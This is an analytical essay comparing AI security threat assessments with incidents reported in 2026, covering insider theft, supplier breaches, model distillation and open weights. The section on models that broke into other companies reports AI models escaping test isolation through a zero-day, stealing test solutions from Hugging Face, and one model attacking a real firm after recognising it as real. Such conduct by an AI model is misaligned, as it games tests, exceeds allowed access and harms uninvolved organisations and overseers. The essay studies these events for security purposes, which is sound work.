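In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, cites this case, a lawsuit by Yahoo against one of its engineers, and an intern who allegedly sabotaged a model's training by changing the code. The report of the intern's sabotage comes from a Chinese news source that Reuters cited, and few details are public.

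The Google case came before RAND's list of attack vectors, so RAND's emphasis on human intelligence was partly a response to known events. The cases do support what experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later judged, that people are the biggest danger to algorithmic insights, since an employee already has a login and knows which files matter.

RAND's study of model weights covers only copying, so it would not have covered the intern's alleged sabotage. IAPS's *AI Integrity* deals with tampering, but it was published after the incident was reported. If the account is accurate, a junior employee used ordinary permissions to carry out the kind of sabotage that several of the assessments describe as a threat from foreign states.

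Gekker and colleagues warn that states also recruit insiders and use deceptive schemes to get their own people into remote jobs, and that conventional background and identity checks may not catch a well-prepared candidate. RAND had listed planted job candidates as a separate attack vector in 2024.

### Attacks through suppliers

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too great a cybersecurity risk for general release. A small group of outsiders reportedly began using it the same day through a supplier's systems, and Anthropic confirmed it was investigating, according to VPN Central's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment*.

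A breach at Mercor, a company that makes training data, had exposed information about Anthropic's other models. The group used this information to guess where Mythos was online, and one member had access from contract work evaluating Anthropic's models. These details come from Bloomberg, as retold in techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation*. The group could use the model but did not copy its weights, so Anthropic could shut them out once it noticed.

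In October 2026, criminals twice attacked Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Fireworks discovered the first attack on 6 October and attributed it to a well-known gang that wanted money. The gang took account and billing information, as well as passwords and keys to other systems.

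The second attack began on 23 October at a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines. A day later the intruders used that company's systems to get into the machines and run their own work on them. They reached internal data, payment records, datasets and other AI-related data. Fireworks notified customers of the breach on 9 November, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The software company Notion then announced that the Fireworks breaches had affected some of its customers. A weakness at a cloud company could therefore expose the data of Notion customers who had never heard of that company or Fireworks.

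RAND anticipated this route in its 2024 list, which has a separate vector for suppliers that hold a company's information. That closely describes Mercor's position. IAPS and Gladstone AI worried more about tampering with chips, cables and power equipment, which none of the cases here involved. This doesn't show they were wrong, because a hidden change to a chip might go unnoticed for years, whereas a company soon hears about it when its customers lose billing data.

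### Models that broke into other companies during tests

Some incidents in 2026 had no human attacker. In July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse hacking tasks and left off the filters it uses in its products to measure their maximum capability.

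The break-in went roughly as follows:

1. The test environment had no direct internet access. Its one permitted connection led to Artifactory, a program that fetches software packages from outside.
2. The models found a zero-day in Artifactory, exploited it, and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access.
3. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test.
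4. They used stolen credentials and further zero-days to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and took test solutions from its main database.

OpenAI published a fuller report in August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also broken into OpenAI's own systems, where they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure, which would help an intruder looking for model weights.

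OpenAI had received warnings. In May an internal team saw one agent using an improvised message board inside the network and others using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the same message board, and the on-call staff let the test continue. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting flaws in their environment when their proper tools did not work.

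The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, of 141,006 test runs reviewed, six had led to break-ins at three organisations. The tests ran in an environment built by the security firm Irregular. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company had noticed.

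| Model | What it did | What happened when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target; extracted credentials and reached several hundred rows of data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and carried on |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran within about an hour; used one victim's credentials to go further | Considered the possibility, then concluded that it was still in a simulation |
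| Research test model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

Anthropic sees its failure as mainly operational and points out that its models did not have to break out of anything. It cautiously suggests that newer models may behave better, since only the newest model stopped, but three unplanned cases with different tasks are too few to establish that.

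The six runs are about one in every 23,500 reviewed. A company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests should therefore expect such failures unless the environment prevents them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists press reports of similar cases at two more developers. Meta said its AI had hacked another company, and Google's Gemini reportedly hacked three.

Several assessments had anticipated part of this. Gladstone AI's 2025 report recounted how OpenAI's o1-preview used an exposed control interface to get the answer to a test, a small version of what happened in July. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* counted a misaligned model as an insider threat, and Gekker and colleagues' panel ranked threat models of AI attacking its own host fifth on its list of cost-effective projects. The standard and that project mainly addressed danger to the laboratory itself. OpenAI did face that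 danger, but most of the organisations that suffered break-ins had no part in the tests.

The failure at OpenAI also supports the case for hardware-enforced isolation. The company described its environment as highly isolated, but the isolation depended on one piece of software having no unknown flaws. Loading the packages in advance and removing the connection would have closed this route, but made testing less convenient.

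### Why some attacks become public

Incident records include only breaches that someone has detected and disclosed. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations its models had broken into, and neither had noticed anything, although the models had used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Hugging Face, by contrast, detected and stopped a far more sophisticated intrusion. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated from April, and the company missed it for about three months. It might have missed it for longer if OpenAI had disclosed nothing.

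Disclosure can take even longer. In early 2023 an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their technology, and stole details of its design. OpenAI told its staff and board that April but kept the breach from the public until The New York Times reported it the following year, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. The intruder reportedly did not get training data, algorithms or customer data. The breach closely resembles RAND's invented example of a secret recipe in a chat channel, which RAND wrote three years later.

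Some kinds of attack are also more likely to become public. A company that loses customer data usually has to tell its customers, as Fireworks did, but a laboratory that loses a training recipe has no customers to notify. Distillation leaves millions of requests in the developer's logs, and American developers have a political reason to publicise it. Theft of weights can be harder to notice because the original file stays in place, and admitting it would embarrass the company and alarm its investors.

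Incident counts therefore can't show which route is most dangerous. They also can't show whether models began breaking out of tests more often in the summer of 2026, because several companies started looking for such cases then. The record is most useful as proof that a route works against real companies. It also shows how small the mistakes can be, since a guessed address and a contractor's login were enough to reach a model that Anthropic had decided not to release.

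### What organisations report about themselves

Surveys can include attacks that never reach the news, but they mostly record opinions. The best known is the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), produced with the consultancy Accenture. It covers organisations that use AI, most of which have no frontier model weights to protect.

The World Economic Forum received 873 survey responses between 25 August and 1 October 2025, and kept 804 from 92 countries after checking respondents' qualifications. These 804 respondents included 316 chief information security officers and 105 chief executives. The rest were other executives, academics, and people from civil society and the public sector.

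One question asked whether each of seven risks had increased, decreased or stayed the same over the past year:

| Risk | Respondents who said it had increased |
|---|---|
| AI vulnerabilities | 87% |
| Cyber-enabled fraud and phishing | 77% |
| Supply chain disruption | 65% |
| Exploitation of software vulnerabilities | 58% |
| Ransomware attack | 54% |
| Insider threat | 32% |
| Denial-of-service attacks | 28% |

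In the Forum's survey, 87 percent of respondents said that the risk from AI vulnerabilities had increased. The Forum wrote that they identified it as the "fastest-growing" risk, but the question did not ask which risk was growing fastest. Respondents could say that all seven risks had increased, and the percentages add up to 401, so on average they chose four. The result shows that concern about AI vulnerabilities is widespread, but not how fast respondents think they are growing or how many attacks have happened.

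Respondents also said which security issue related to generative AI worried them most. Data leaks were named by 34 percent, up from 22 percent a year earlier, and attackers' growing abilities by 29 percent, down from 47 percent. Only 13 percent chose the technical security of the AI systems themselves, which is the main subject of the other assessments. Many respondents who reported rising "AI vulnerabilities" may therefore have been thinking of data leaks, such as an employee pasting confidential files into a chatbot.

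Chief executives ranked AI vulnerabilities second among the risks to their own organisations. CISOs, who are closer to the problem, ranked them below ransomware, supply chain disruption and the exploitation of software vulnerabilities. CISOs may be slow to recognise a new danger, or chief executives may be reacting to headlines, but we can't tell which from the survey.

The Forum reports that chief executives of highly resilient organisations rank AI vulnerabilities first, while those whose organisations have insufficient resilience rank them fourth. It concludes that resilient organisations are more attuned to new risks. However, both groups are so small that a few different answers could have changed the order. The published percentages all fit 27 chief executives in the first group and 16 in the second. The executives also rated their own organisations' resilience.

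Sixty-four percent of respondents said they had a process to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37 percent in the 2025 edition. This includes 40 percent who review their tools periodically and 24 percent who do so once. Another 29 percent had no such process, and 7 percent did not know. Ninety-four percent thought AI would be the most significant driver of change in cybersecurity over the next year, compared with 66 percent for a similar statement in the 2025 edition. That figure covers AI used by attackers and defenders, so it is little evidence of weaknesses in AI systems themselves.

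The World Economic Forum does not describe any random sampling, and a change in who chose to answer could account for part of the rise from 37 to 64 percent. Chance alone would not explain a rise that large in a random sample of 804, which would have a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. A "process" could also mean anything from a full red-team attack to a form that a supplier fills in.

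The World Economic Forum thanks organisations such as the Cloud Security Alliance and the Cyber Threat Alliance for contributing to the survey. If these groups passed it on to their members, the sample would over-represent people who already take security seriously, and the share of all organisations that check their AI tools would be lower than 64 percent. Accenture, whose staff were among the lead authors, sells cybersecurity services and benefits when executives worry about new risks. The published questions and sample sizes let readers correct for some of this. The questions also show that respondents were not asked which risk was growing fastest.

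## Where the assessments agree and where they differ

The assessments rarely contradict one another, mainly because they rarely address the same question. In six of them, the researchers chose which dangers to examine, so it makes sense to compare their choices. The table leaves out attack contests, company ratings and engineering designs because they usually start from a danger that somebody else has picked.

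A danger is "central" if it is one of an assessment's main categories, findings or recommendations, and "mentioned" if it comes up only as part of another topic. "Out of scope" means the authors set limits that exclude it. A dash means the danger is absent from the main findings, though the assessment may include a passing remark about it.

| Danger | RAND on weights (2024) | IAPS on data centres (2025) | Gladstone AI (2025) | Brass-Gershovich and colleagues on know-how (2026) | Hurel and colleagues on evaluators (2026) | Gekker and colleagues on priorities (2026) |
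|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft by states | Central | Central | Central | Out of scope | Central | Central |
| Leaked know-how | Out of scope | Mentioned | Mentioned | Central | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Insiders | Central | – | Central | Central | Mentioned | Central |
| Supply chains | Central | Central | Central | Central | – | Mentioned |
| Physical and side-channel attack | Central | Central | Central | Central | – | Mentioned |
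| Manipulation of models | Out of scope | Out of scope | – | Mentioned | Central | Central |
| Poisoned training | Out of scope | Out of scope | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| AI agents attacking their hosts | – | – | Central | Mentioned | – | Central |
| Evaluators' access | – | – | – | – | Central | Mentioned |
| Distillation | Mentioned | Out of scope | – | Mentioned | Mentioned | – |

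### Why an empty cell is not a disagreement

Asher Brass-Gershovich co-wrote three of these studies, including the IAPS study and the RAND study on know-how. The three neglected attacks in the IAPS study do not include recruiting insiders, while the experts in the RAND study considered human intelligence the highest-priority threat. This difference need not mean that Brass-Gershovich changed views, because IAPS asked what people who plan, build and run data centres should do, while RAND asked how secrets leave a company.

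IAPS leaves out decisions about developing and deploying models, and RAND leaves out tampering and misuse, though both describe what they exclude as important. The assessments differ partly because they were written at different times. In 2024 few people worried that an agent might break into the servers it ran on, but by 2026 OpenAI's models had done something close to that.

None of the six assessments focuses on poisoned training data or distillation, although the evidence for both is strong. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with 250 documents, and Alhajjar and colleagues judged training data to be the riskiest component of generative AI. Distillation is the best-documented way of copying American models. Both attacks use channels that developers keep open on purpose, public text for poisoning and customer access for distillation, so research on keeping intruders out is less useful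 against them.

The AI industry gives distillation more weight. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a congressional subcommittee, Chris Meserole (2026) argued that distillation makes every other threat worse, because the copy gains the original's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier then publishes the copy, criminals can use it too. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies lose business to such copies, but the point about safeguards is valid regardless of their commercial interest.

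### What they agree on

The assessments agree most firmly that ordinary company security cannot keep out a capable state. RAND concluded this from interviews, Gladstone AI from interviews and a site visit, and Anthropic has admitted it of its own security.

The assessments also broadly agree that software is only part of the problem. Insiders, supply chains, and physical or side-channel attacks are each central to four of the six. Data-centre professionals appear increasingly to share this view. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites a survey in which 61 percent named physical security as a leading threat to American data centres, up from 40 percent in 2024 and ahead of ransomware. The survey measured concern rather than actual attacks, but it did not rely on the specialists who wrote the other studies.

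Most of the assessors also want work on buildings, chips and vetting to start years before anyone needs it. They accept that the strictest measures slow research, but disagree about when the slowdown is justified.

### Weights or know-how first

In 2024 RAND gave priority to protecting model weights because a laboratory has a better chance of defending a very large file. Two years later Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argued that some insights are in certain respects more valuable than any single model, since a thief can keep using them to build new models.

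Their figures show how quickly a stolen model becomes outdated. Each year, better algorithms have tripled what a given amount of computing power can do, while the computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold. Together, these increase "effective" computing power about fifteenfold a year. If this continued, a thief who stole the best model and could not improve it would, two years later, face competitors whose models were trained with about 225 times as much effective computing power (15² = 225).

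This makes know-how the better target only for a thief with the means to use it, such as a state with its own laboratories. A criminal gang would probably prefer to steal the model, though it could sell stolen know-how to someone with more resources.

The two studies are also partly compatible. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend their measures in addition to suitable protection for the weights, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them. A laboratory therefore needs reasonable weight security whichever study it follows. The studies still differ on where it should spend additional money, and the answer depends on which thieves it is worried about.

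### Theft or manipulation first

RAND and IAPS have each published work on both sides of this dispute. RAND published the study of weight theft and the work of Alhajjar and colleagues on flaws in models. IAPS published its data-centre study and later *AI Integrity*, which calls tampering the neglected problem.

One reason to rank manipulation above theft is that it is more common. Attackers jailbreak models and inject prompts easily and often, while nobody has confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. The argument for putting theft first is that a developer cannot recall a stolen copy, but can withdraw or retrain a manipulated model once somebody notices. The right order also depends on the organisation. A hospital that rents a chatbot has no weights to guard and should worry about what a malicious document could make the chatbot do, whereas the developer has both problems.

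Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), computer scientists at the University of Surrey, argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that much of the near-term danger lies in how organisations deploy and contain capable models. They object to accounts of the Hugging Face break-in that describe OpenAI's models as having "gone rogue". In their view, the models followed instructions to find complex paths through a computer system, and the people who reduced the safeguards and did not properly isolate the test were at fault.

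Gekker and colleagues' panel, by contrast, wanted threat models in which the AI is the attacker, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* treats a misaligned model as an insider. OpenAI's investigation gives some support to both views. It found that poor isolation let the models out, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for exploiting flaws in their environment. Better isolation would have stopped this break-in, but it would not have changed the models' tendency to exploit such flaws.

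Defences against agents that are tricked and agents that cause harm themselves overlap. Meserole recommends checking whether an agent can access private data, read untrusted material and communicate with the outside. An agent that can do all three can read a malicious web page and send its user's files to the page's author. For risky uses, Meserole suggests that no single agent should have all three abilities. This limits the damage in both cases but makes the agent less useful.

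### Company action or state control

RAND wrote both of its threat models for companies. In 2024 it excluded government action, and in 2026 it again described internal measures rather than regulation. But in both studies RAND says that the highest levels of protection might need help from the national security community.

IAPS, by contrast, expects companies to spend too little on security if governments leave it to them. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, IAPS asked the White House for a national security strategy on frontier AI that included stronger protection of model weights, according to Digital Watch's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warns of frontier AI cybersecurity risks*. Gladstone AI went much further, describing a government-backed project with its own sites.

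Most assessors expect companies to handle security up to about SL3. Above that level, they see a role for the state but disagree about whether it should help, set rules or take charge. Companies have a reason to want rules that bind everyone, because a laboratory that slows its research to improve security may fall behind competitors that do not.

Competition worries the laboratories' own staff for a wider reason. Willison (2026) recounts in *Open letters about AI development* that 1,324 employees of frontier companies signed a letter in July 2026 about the speed of research rather than the protection of weights. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development.

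State control has drawbacks that the American studies barely consider. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that when the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy in their contracts. A country that relied on such a model for cyber defence would have lost part of that defence because of an ally's decision. They recommend negotiated guarantees of access, the ability to run models domestically, and open-weight models as a fallback.

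### The same recommendations, by different means

| Recommendation | Supporters | What they dispute or leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | RAND, Gekker and colleagues | When chips will resist physical attack |
| Limits on who can reach secrets | RAND, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | How few people, and at what cost to research |
| Security standards for AI | IAPS, Foundation for American Innovation, Meserole | How much has to be new |
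| Sharing information about incidents | IAPS, Gekker and colleagues, Hurel and colleagues, Meserole | Compulsory or voluntary; new channels or old ones |
| Testing and audits by outsiders | Hurel and colleagues, Gekker and colleagues | How much access is enough |

The assessments disagree less than they appear to about whether advanced AI needs new security standards. Meserole told Congress that new AI capabilities do not demand new security practices, and listed familiar ones such as layered defences, access controls and authorised attacks. He accepts, however, that agents fail in unpredictable ways that traditional security was not designed to handle. The Foundation for American Innovation also wants to build on existing standards, by extending a NIST catalogue to cover checkpoints and chip networks. Established practice covers most of what RAND asks for at the lower security levels, but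 not the tamper-proof device RAND proposed for SL5.

The disagreement over information sharing is more practical. IAPS prefers a legal duty to report, with a voluntary arrangement as an alternative. Meserole wants to strengthen existing channels, including one among the Forum's six members, and warns that too many reports could cause important ones to be missed. He also wants clear guidance on what companies may tell each other under antitrust and export-control law. Voluntary channels are quicker to set up, but they depend on the breached company choosing to report. OpenAI did not report its 2023 breach to the authorities, which is the obvious argument for a legal duty.

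Confidential computing might also ease the conflict between secrecy and outside testing. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes keeping the model inside protected hardware and giving evaluators a standard interface to its internal signals, but not to the weights. A controlled exit would limit how much data they could take out. This would protect better against copying than against leaks of know-how, since an evaluator may still learn something valuable from the permitted signals and remember it.

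### How independent the agreement is

The author lists and acknowledgements show that the six assessments did not come from six separate groups, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had.

| Person | Roles |
|---|---|
| Sella Nevo | Co-wrote RAND's studies of weights and know-how, and the priorities study |
| Dan Lahav | Co-wrote the study of weights and the priorities study |
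| Asher Brass-Gershovich | Co-wrote the IAPS data-centre study, the study of know-how and the priorities study |
| Rachel Steratore | Co-wrote the study of know-how and the priorities study |
| Vijay Bolina, Lisa Einstein, Nicole Nichols | Advised on the study of weights, then co-wrote the priorities study |
| Omer Nevo | Took part in RUSI's taskforce and co-wrote the priorities study |
| Michael Vermeer | Reviewed both RAND studies |

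Eight of the priorities study's twelve authors had therefore written or contributed to at least one of the other assessments. Some overlap is unavoidable because the field is young and few people know both frontier AI and state espionage. RAND also states in its acknowledgements that advising on a study does not mean endorsing it. Still, when the priorities study repeats RAND's call for a tamper-proof weight module, the agreement is not fully independent, because some of the same people contributed to both studies.

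If *n* judgements share an average correlation ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent judgements. With a correlation of 0.5, six assessments are as reliable as about 1.7 independent ones (6 ÷ 3.5). Nobody has measured the true correlation, so this figure is only an illustration, but it shows how much weaker agreement among many assessments is as evidence when their judgements are correlated.

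Funding is harder to trace, because RAND does not name the supporters who paid for its study of weights. Readers therefore cannot compare them with the donor list that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer to. One company, Google, does recur. It paid for RUSI's study of evaluators' access and belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, whose attendees commented on RAND's draft framework for know-how. Companies that the framework might one day bind therefore helped to refine it.

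Several of these sources also use RAND's terms. The *SL5 Standard* takes its name and goal from RAND's security levels, Google DeepMind used the levels to set targets, and the Financial Times described reviews that graded two companies by them. In *Picking AI's brain*, Salminen and Bruny summarise RAND's categories of attack and recommend its study to businesses that use or develop AI. Shared terms make comparison easier, but they also spread the gaps in RAND's study, such as its omission of backdoors.

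Some agreement remains after allowing for this overlap. O'Brien and colleagues recruited their respondents mainly from published researchers, not from RAND's contacts, and those respondents also rated confidential computing highly. The incidents of 2026 showed, independently of any expert panel, that attackers can get in through suppliers. Gladstone AI's investigation looks independent too, but most of its sources are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check whether they overlap with RAND's.

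### The case for publishing weights

All six assessments deal mainly with models whose owners want to keep the weights secret. A large part of the industry thinks more models should be open. On 24 July 2026 a group of companies led by Microsoft published a joint statement in favour of open weights, and 235 had signed it by early August, according to Willison.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) defends open weights on security as well as economic grounds. It argues that intruders can breach closed models, which can also fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. If everyone depends on a few of them, each becomes a single point of failure. Open weights, it says, let many researchers look for flaws and give defenders tools comparable to the attackers'. It concedes that a developer loses control of weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace.

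They also defend distillation as a normal technique and want targeted legal action against unlawful copying. Five of the Frontier Model Forum's six members, all except Anthropic, signed weeks after Meserole warned Congress about distillation. The two positions are compatible, because Meserole also accepts that distillation has many legitimate uses. Neither position settles how a developer or a court should tell legitimate distillation from unlawful copying.

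Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days after the date of the letter. He wrote that the company had never sought a ban and that it considered open models without dangerous abilities a public good. But he doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defences would take years to deploy. He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and many of the signatories sell chips, computing or services that open models make more useful.

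The evidence on misuse is mixed. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* cites research that found no evidence that open models are more vulnerable to misuse than closed ones. But Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced open models with their safeguards deliberately removed.

A test from July 2026, which Woodward and Rogoyski describe, is more specific. British and American government institutes examined Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to publish:

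| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Running their own code by exploiting browser-engine flaws (41 tasks) | 0 | 20 on average |
| Completing a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | 1 attempt in 10 | 6 or 7 attempts in 10 |

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so the table compares what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do. The results suggest that in mid-2026 keeping models closed still put some dangerous abilities out of general reach, but that an open model could already carry out a whole intrusion against a weakly defended network.

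The gap between open and closed models affects how valuable it is to secure model weights. If open models trail closed ones by six months, even perfect protection keeps a given ability scarce for only about six months, although it may keep a particular model secret for longer. Poisoning, prompt injection and badly contained agents are still problems for open models, and anyone who downloads an open model also needs to know that nobody has altered the file.

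### Resilience instead of secrecy

Others would start by making society better able to withstand attacks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences beyond aligning models and stopping their spread. They call resilience the most neglected of these defences. A resilient society limits the damage when an attack succeeds, for instance with backup systems, quick software repairs and hospitals that can work without their computers. These measures help whether the attacker stole, downloaded or trained the model.

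The researchers made the claim that resilience is neglected when they announced a new nonprofit, and they don't measure how neglected it is. IAPS makes a similar claim about integrity, and each group is arguing for the subject it works on. But the assessments do give the complaint some support. RAND chose not to cover how to limit harm after a theft, and Gekker and colleagues' incident plans mostly concern what AI companies and their customers should do.

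*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, argues that American critical infrastructure is coming to depend on AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. For a power company, the urgent question may be whether it can keep supplying electricity when its AI system fails, whatever the cause.

One objection concerns how powerful AI will become. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI is transformative in the way electricity was, and not a separate, possibly superintelligent species. A critic replied in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and that superintelligent AI would bring far greater changes. If the critic is right, institutions may not adapt in time. The 2026 article partly anticipates this objection, since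 its authors expect rapid progress and plan to study whether AI can automate AI research.

Another objection is that basic precautions may stop working. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-assisted campaigns observed so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as missing updates and default passwords, and conclude that AI does not yet get attackers into systems with sound basic security. The break-in at Hugging Face counts against that conclusion, because OpenAI's models used flaws that no update could have fixed at the time. Basic precautions still reduce the number of easy targets, but they would not have been enough to prevent this break-in.

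The best reason to pursue both secrecy and preparation is that a dangerous new ability may spread before a country is ready for it. If a country needed three years to prepare and secrecy delayed the spread by one, its exposure would fall from three years to two, but only if it used the delay to prepare.
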